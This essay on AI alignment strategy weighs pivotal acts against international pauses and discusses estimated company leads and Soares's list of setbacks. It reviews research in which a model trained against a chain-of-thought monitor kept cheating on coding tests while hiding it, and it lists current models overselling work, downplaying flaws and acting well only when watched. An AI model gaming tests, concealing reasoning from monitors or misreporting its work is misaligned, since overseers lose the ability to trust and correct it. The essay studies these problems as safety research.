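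One reader replied that people who favour pivotal acts are more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions, rather than committing a fallacy, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another suggested that a safe AGI could protect people with vaccines, deterrence and negotiation while other projects carried on. But this reader noted as a major limitation that safety takes time and money, so less cautious projects might overtake the careful one even after it had built the first AGI.

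Defenders of pivotal acts say pivotal processes have the same problem. Each additional institution takes time to persuade, and the careful project is already slower than its rivals. They compare this with American regulators' restrictions on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from faulty tests but did far more harm by limiting testing. The comparison supports Critch's opponents only if outsiders are slow to act. Another commenter on Critch's post suggested a tradeoff between technical and political ability, where a project with less of one needs more of the other. Critch liked this suggestion, and it seems more accurate than describing a choice between one company acting alone and a broad coalition.

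A different objection is that the concept of a pivotal act misframes the problem. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding many layers of protection, so that a failure in one place doesn't spread, rather than through one decisive intervention. AI might become safer in a similar way, through many moderate pressures, including the commercial value of systems that do what their users want. On this view, people searching for pivotal acts are drawn to dramatic stories about nanobots because these are easier to picture than gradual change.

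One reply is that AGI is new in history and works in its own way, so a general rule about complex systems can't show whether AGI is an exception to it. Another is that many plans that sound helpful still never get the world out of the acute risk period. Whether a plan would do that seems like a fair test of the plan, but this doesn't show that a single act has to pass the test, since several smaller measures could pass it together.

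Yudkowsky is doubtful about coordination for another reason. In September 2021, he said his gloom was mainly about technical difficulties rather than social ones. Even if a handful of leading projects cooperated perfectly, he thought, they wouldn't know how to align an AGI powerful enough to stop the next group, which would build its own between three months and two years later. When a participant objected that this still sounded like a failure of coordination by humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky said he hadn't been considering coordination on that scale because it was so unlikely. In his view, extra time is useless unless somebody has alignment work that can succeed within that time.

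### How long are leads now?

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research planned for several possibilities in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, published in October 2025. They differ mainly in how much time the developers have:

- Plan A assumes a strong international agreement that allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years.
- Plan B assumes that the US government makes the lead of American companies a top priority, which gives them one to three years to spend on safety.
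- Plan C assumes little help from government and a leading company that is willing to spend much of its own lead, which Greenblatt puts at two to nine months over less careful companies.
- Plan D assumes a leading company that isn't willing to spend much of it, with a small group of concerned staff doing what they can.

Even the longest lead in Plan C is shorter than the year of delay Yudkowsky considered unavoidable. The company could still do useful safety work during its lead, but it wouldn't have time for many of the retraining runs Soares describes.

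One participant in the debate over pivotal acts had earlier guessed, similarly, that OpenAI led the rest of the world by about six months. He expected alignment to become much easier once people know what AGI looks like, but not easy enough to solve in that time. These estimates are informal, and outsiders can't easily check them because companies keep their strongest models private. But both are hard to reconcile with the lead of a year or two that Yudkowsky wanted in 2017.

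### Getting time by agreement

A company that stops to repair its system loses some of its lead, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in 2026. If every project has to stop, no project falls behind the others.

MIRI has moved towards the second approach, and began shifting from technical research to policy and communication in 2023. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for MIRI's technical governance team, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for an international "Off Switch". This would be the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor advanced AI development and stop it on demand, chiefly by controlling specialised chips. They want countries to eventually use it for a Halt, a worldwide moratorium that would last, possibly for decades, until researchers can justify confidence that it is safe to resume.

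Barnett and Scher contrast this with a US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. Such a project would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid misalignment and convert its technical advantage into a decisive one. This is close to steps 3 to 5 of the 2017 chain, with a government in place of a company. They rate its risks of war, harmful lock-in and loss of control of AI as high. They rate the Halt's risks of war and loss of control as low and its risk of lock-in as medium, though they concede that it is hard to bring about and is not a complete strategy.

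Others want to slow development without stopping it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discussed one such proposal, "AI 2040", with Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. In it, he and his co-authors imagine the United States and China making their AI research highly transparent to each other, so that neither feels it has to race.

A company that stops for three months on its own uses up a quarter of a one-year lead, or half of a six-month one. If an agreement makes its rivals stop too, the company keeps its lead over them, but a competitor outside the agreement still gains ground.

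A Halt could give researchers decades, but only if it lasted. Supporters of a managed slowdown say that Halts often broke down in war games they ran, and that over 30 years a country might pull out at a far worse moment. They also want to use powerful but still controllable AI systems to speed up safety research. Supporters of a Halt doubt that a system able to do the hard parts of that research would still be safe to use. One participant in this debate thinks the choice depends on how much each additional year improves the chance of successful alignment. If the first two years would bring most of the possible improvement, a managed slowdown looks attractive. If success takes decades of work, neither a slowdown of a few years nor any lead a company could plausibly build would be enough.

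## How did readers respond, and how does the list compare with AI systems in 2026?

Few readers responded directly to Soares's list. One, who had skimmed it very briefly, appreciated how concrete it was but called it "very off-target" in asking what the system's goals are. This reader doubted that "goals" was a good way to describe the systems people were likely to build. The objection applies most to entry (c), where the developers try to give the system a goal of their choosing. If training produces a set of habits that vary with the situation, there may be no single goal to replace.

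A second reader was more pessimistic than Soares. Wherever Soares writes that the code must be refactored, this reader would add that perhaps nobody on the team has a workable plan, and the team uses up its lead brainstorming. That possibility would make the delay much harder to estimate. It also fits the helpless team in Soares's 2022 preface better than the list does.

Another reader liked the list but wanted a paragraph on the other large classes of problem that could use up a lead, and one on the temptations and deployment difficulties that Soares mentions only in passing. The reader didn't know of any analysis of them. The request is reasonable, since Soares warns that his examples come from a narrow part of the range of possible problems but doesn't describe the rest.

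The last of these readers tried to summarise the list and kept noticing more ways things could go wrong. They ended up with some crude heuristics and a few examples, but no underlying principle, and asked whether Soares had intended that. He probably did in part, because he wanted people to expect obstacles they hadn't thought of. But without a principle, it's hard to tell whether a new kind of AI system would have the same problems.

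### Later versions of the argument

Soares came closer to stating a principle in January 2023, when he predicted that "the first minds humanity makes will be a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate goal that the rest of the mind pursues in a unified way. Such a mind's eventual behavior would depend on how it reflects on and resolves the tensions between its parts. He thinks developers will lack the mastery of cognition needed to give it even something close to a stable "goal slot" unless they choose more understandable approaches from the start.

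This connects several entries that look separate in the list, including the tangled code in (k) and the missing central procedure in (c). It also partly answers the reader who disliked talk of goals, because Soares agrees that the first systems won't contain a tidy goal and sees that as the difficulty.

His colleague Bensinger gave the wider case a more formal shape that May, after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for an argument with explicit premises. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* has five, about AGI that can reason across the hard sciences as well as people can:

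1. By default, such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided they understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake.
2. By default, they won't value it.
3. By default, developers will make early systems capable enough to do it.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come first, then the first three premises make catastrophe very likely.
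5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.

Bensinger describes some of the same obstacles as Soares. He expects that training an AGI to stop thinking whenever it approaches a dangerous topic, as in entry (b), would either fail or cripple the system. He has similar doubts about limiting how hard an AGI optimises, as in (g). But the team in Soares's list loses months to these problems, while Bensinger uses them to argue that even the most careful developers will fail by default.

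Bensinger also means less by "goals" than the objecting reader feared. In his sense, a system has goals if it steers towards outcomes. It does not need a separate goal component, a single aim shared by all its parts, or aims that stay the same over time. This makes his argument harder to refute by showing that a neural network is messy inside, but it does not settle which outcomes a messy system would steer towards.

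### Does good behaviour last?

An April 2026 post, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, quotes Soares's 2023 prediction and tentatively disagrees with it. Its author thinks today's language models are helpful, honest and harmless in most situations, and that continued training could keep them that way as they become more capable.

The post describes Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, as one example of how developers get this behaviour. Developers collect prompts that have previously drawn harmful answers from a model. The model answers each one, then criticises its answer against a written principle and revises it, several times. Developers train the model on the final revisions, then use reinforcement learning, with another model rating the answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

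In entry (c), the programmers have to locate the concept of a nanofabricator and connect it to whatever drives the system. Today a user can type the request and the model will interpret the words correctly, so nobody has to find a goal inside the network. The model can also reply with a clarifying question in plain English, which removes much of the translation work in (d). But a system can interpret a request correctly without giving it much weight. The remaining problem is to make the request, and the intention behind it, govern what the system does when it could score better by doing something else.

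Current models sometimes fail at this. The post cites Ryan Greenblatt's list of their faults, which include overselling unfinished work, downplaying problems, cheating on tasks, and not mentioning obvious flaws unless asked. Its author thinks training these faults away is more likely to produce real alignment than hidden scheming, but isn't confident.

Steven Byrnes, who also doubted that engineers could write a specification for AGI, doubts that the effects of character training will last. He expects a superintelligence to need open-ended learning from its own experience, and thinks whatever objective drives this learning will gradually dilute the good character its developers gave it. He also thinks character training works now because models have learned from human writing, in which people who promise honesty are more likely to be honest. If everyone who wrote "I'm gonna be honest" had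 then lied, training a model to make the same promise would teach it to lie.

The post's author replies that developers could repeat the character training throughout. People also learn new skills all their lives, mostly in service of values they already hold, and they often notice when the results conflict with those values. It is still an open question whether repeating the training would work on a system that learns mainly from its own successes.

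Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks well of current models' alignment but remains very worried about later models. In early 2024 he estimated the chance that each of three sources of serious misalignment would prove catastrophic: 5–10% for scaling up the initial training, 10–15% for reinforcement learning that accidentally selects a bad persona, and 20–25% for large amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world. Two years later he thought the first was less likely and had barely changed his mind about the other two. His view resembles entry (l), where faults appear only as the team makes the system more capable, so good behaviour in 2026 is weaker evidence against Soares than it seems.

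### What happens when developers train against a monitor?

OpenAI has tested a mild version of the danger in Soares's preface, that training a system against a tool that reveals its bad thoughts teaches the system to hide them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, for instance by making the automatic tests pass without writing the code they were meant to check. A second model checked the first model's chain of thought (the reasoning written out before its answer) for signs of cheating.

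The monitor was useful while the researchers only observed the model, because the model often wrote down its plan to cheat. When they made the monitor's judgment part of the reward, the model learned to keep cheating without making it obvious in its reasoning.

The two parts of the reward conflicted. The model was rewarded for passing the tests, even by cheating, and penalized for reasoning that revealed the cheating, so it could satisfy both parts by cheating without revealing it in its reasoning. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses conflicts of this kind to predict when training on a chain of thought will make it less informative. If honest reasoning also helps the model earn the rest of its reward, the model has no such incentive to hide anything.

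This is good evidence for the mechanism Soares described, though the hidden thoughts were about cheating on programming tasks. It is weaker evidence that the tool must always fail. The research organisation FAR.AI found that training against a lie detector could produce either honesty or evasion, depending partly on how reliable the detector was.

Writers and researchers disagree about what developers should train a model on. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz would train only on its final output, not on its reasoning or anything interpretability tools reveal. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on the output, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sees no principled reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. He argues that all training uses some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that a model's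 internals might show things its behaviour can't, such as whether it acted well only because it knew somebody was watching.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours a compromise in which developers train on some detectors and reserve others for testing. A detector not used in training gives more trustworthy results, but developers lose time whenever a model fails. As an invented example, suppose half of all training runs produce an honest model, each run takes three months, the detector never raises a false alarm, and the team starts a new run whenever the detector finds a problem.

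| How the team uses its detector | Runs that produce an honest model | Dishonest models it catches | Honest share of models that pass | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only for testing | 50% | 90% | 91% | 2.5 months |
| In training, which only teaches concealment | 50% | 20% | 56% | 0.3 months |
| In training, which also improves honesty | 70% | 20% | 74% | 0.2 months |

Training against the detector saves more than two months in this example, but leaves the team with a much less trustworthy model. The training would have to make about 89% of runs honest to match the 91% in the first row. A team with a rival close behind would be tempted to use the faster method, and its detector would then rarely warn it of the mistake.

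### How opaque are the systems now?

The internal activity of AI systems in 2026 is easier to record than Soares feared. In entry (a), the team may have to refactor its code just to collect a record of the system's thoughts. A language model's internal activity consists of arrays of numbers that its developers can save at any step, though working out what the numbers mean is still difficult.

Even knowing what each part of a network does might not be enough. Somebody could know the job of nearly every employee in a large company and still miss fraud that shows only in how the employees' work fits together. Soares's entry (a) includes the similar case where a thought arises from interactions between many scattered parts.

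How much opacity matters depends on how developers try to align the system. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes the main alternative to training on imperfect measures of good behaviour as using a deep understanding of the model's internals to write the intended goal directly into it. The programmers in (c) attempt something close to this, but they can't do it with a network they can't read. Constitutional AI doesn't need that understanding, but developers who use it on an opaque network have fewer ways to check what the training produced.

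### Which entries no longer fit?

Several examples in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* suppose internal machinery that a language model lacks, at least as separate, hand-built modules. In (c), subsystems X and Z exchange results through a fixed location. In (g), one component gets as much as it can out of the memory. The system in (h) divides its resources among subgoals, and the one in (l) schedules its own work and runs an internal market. A language model passes each fragment of text through the same series of layers, and ordinary software outside the network handles the memory and scheduling. Soares said that DeepAI trained its system end to end, so his modules could have formed during training, and a language model may contain loose equivalents that nobody has identified.

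Many large models contain a small counterpart to the internal market in (l). They send each fragment of text to a few of their many sub-networks, and during training a handful of sub-networks can end up processing most of the text, much like the cliques that hoard "wealth" in Soares's example. Designers usually prevent this by adding a term to the training objective that spreads the text more evenly. Soares expected such an imbalance to be hard to understand and fix, but this one had a fairly simple fix.

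Modules have also come back outside the network. Developers surround a model with software that gives it tools and stored notes and lets it hand tasks to other copies of itself. These parts mostly communicate in text and ordinary code, so an engineer can insert a check between two of them without retraining anything. That is much easier than the repairs in (k), as long as the text reflects what the models are doing.

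Entry (p), about a system that hostile people can trick, fits today's models well. Soares imagined that hardening a system against such people would be an emergency that takes many months at the end of a project. But the prompts that developers collect for Constitutional AI show that this work is now an ordinary part of training.

### What would a short pause cost?

Some problems might delay a team by weeks rather than months. For example, a company might find that one of its models got onto the internet during training, and stop all its most important training for three weeks while it builds better containment. It would lose about a third of a two-month lead or 8% of a nine-month lead. Greenblatt gave two to nine months as the range for a leading company.

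The pause can be that short because rebuilding a container takes much less time than redesigning the model inside it. If the model got online only because somebody had left a connection open, closing the connection solves the problem. But if the model tends to seek access, the new container removes the opportunity but not the tendency, and Soares would call that treating a symptom.

### Could AI do the repairs?

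Soares measures delays in months of human work, and language models that write code could do some of that work. They are well suited to refactoring, which Soares mentions repeatedly, because engineers can test whether the new code still does what the old code did.

But rivals have AI too, so faster repairs can still leave a team with less time to spare. Suppose a team is 12 months ahead and needs 10 months for repairs, which leaves two months to spare. If AI doubles everyone's speed, the repairs take five months and the rival catches up in six, which leaves only one.

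The speed-up may also be uneven. Suppose a team has a twelve-month lead and needs ten months for repairs, four to rewrite code and six to work out what the system's internals mean. Without AI, it would finish two months before its rival arrives. If AI makes the rewriting four times as fast but the work on the internals only one and a half times as fast, the repairs take five months. If AI also makes the rival three times as fast, the rival arrives after four months, one month before the repairs are finished.

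Google DeepMind's paper on its approach to AGI safety is more hopeful, mentioning that if AI greatly accelerates capabilities work, it could accelerate safety work to match. But rohinmshah points out in *rohinmshah's Shortform* that the paper includes this among its background assumptions, and he doesn't think it's reasonable to call it a plan.

The leading team's AI may be better than anything its rivals can use, but in Soares's scenario that AI is the system with the fault. A model that oversells unfinished work and leaves flaws unmentioned could still speed up the refactoring, where tests catch many of its mistakes. Using it to judge whether a deeper repair had worked would be much riskier, so people would have to check that themselves at human speed.
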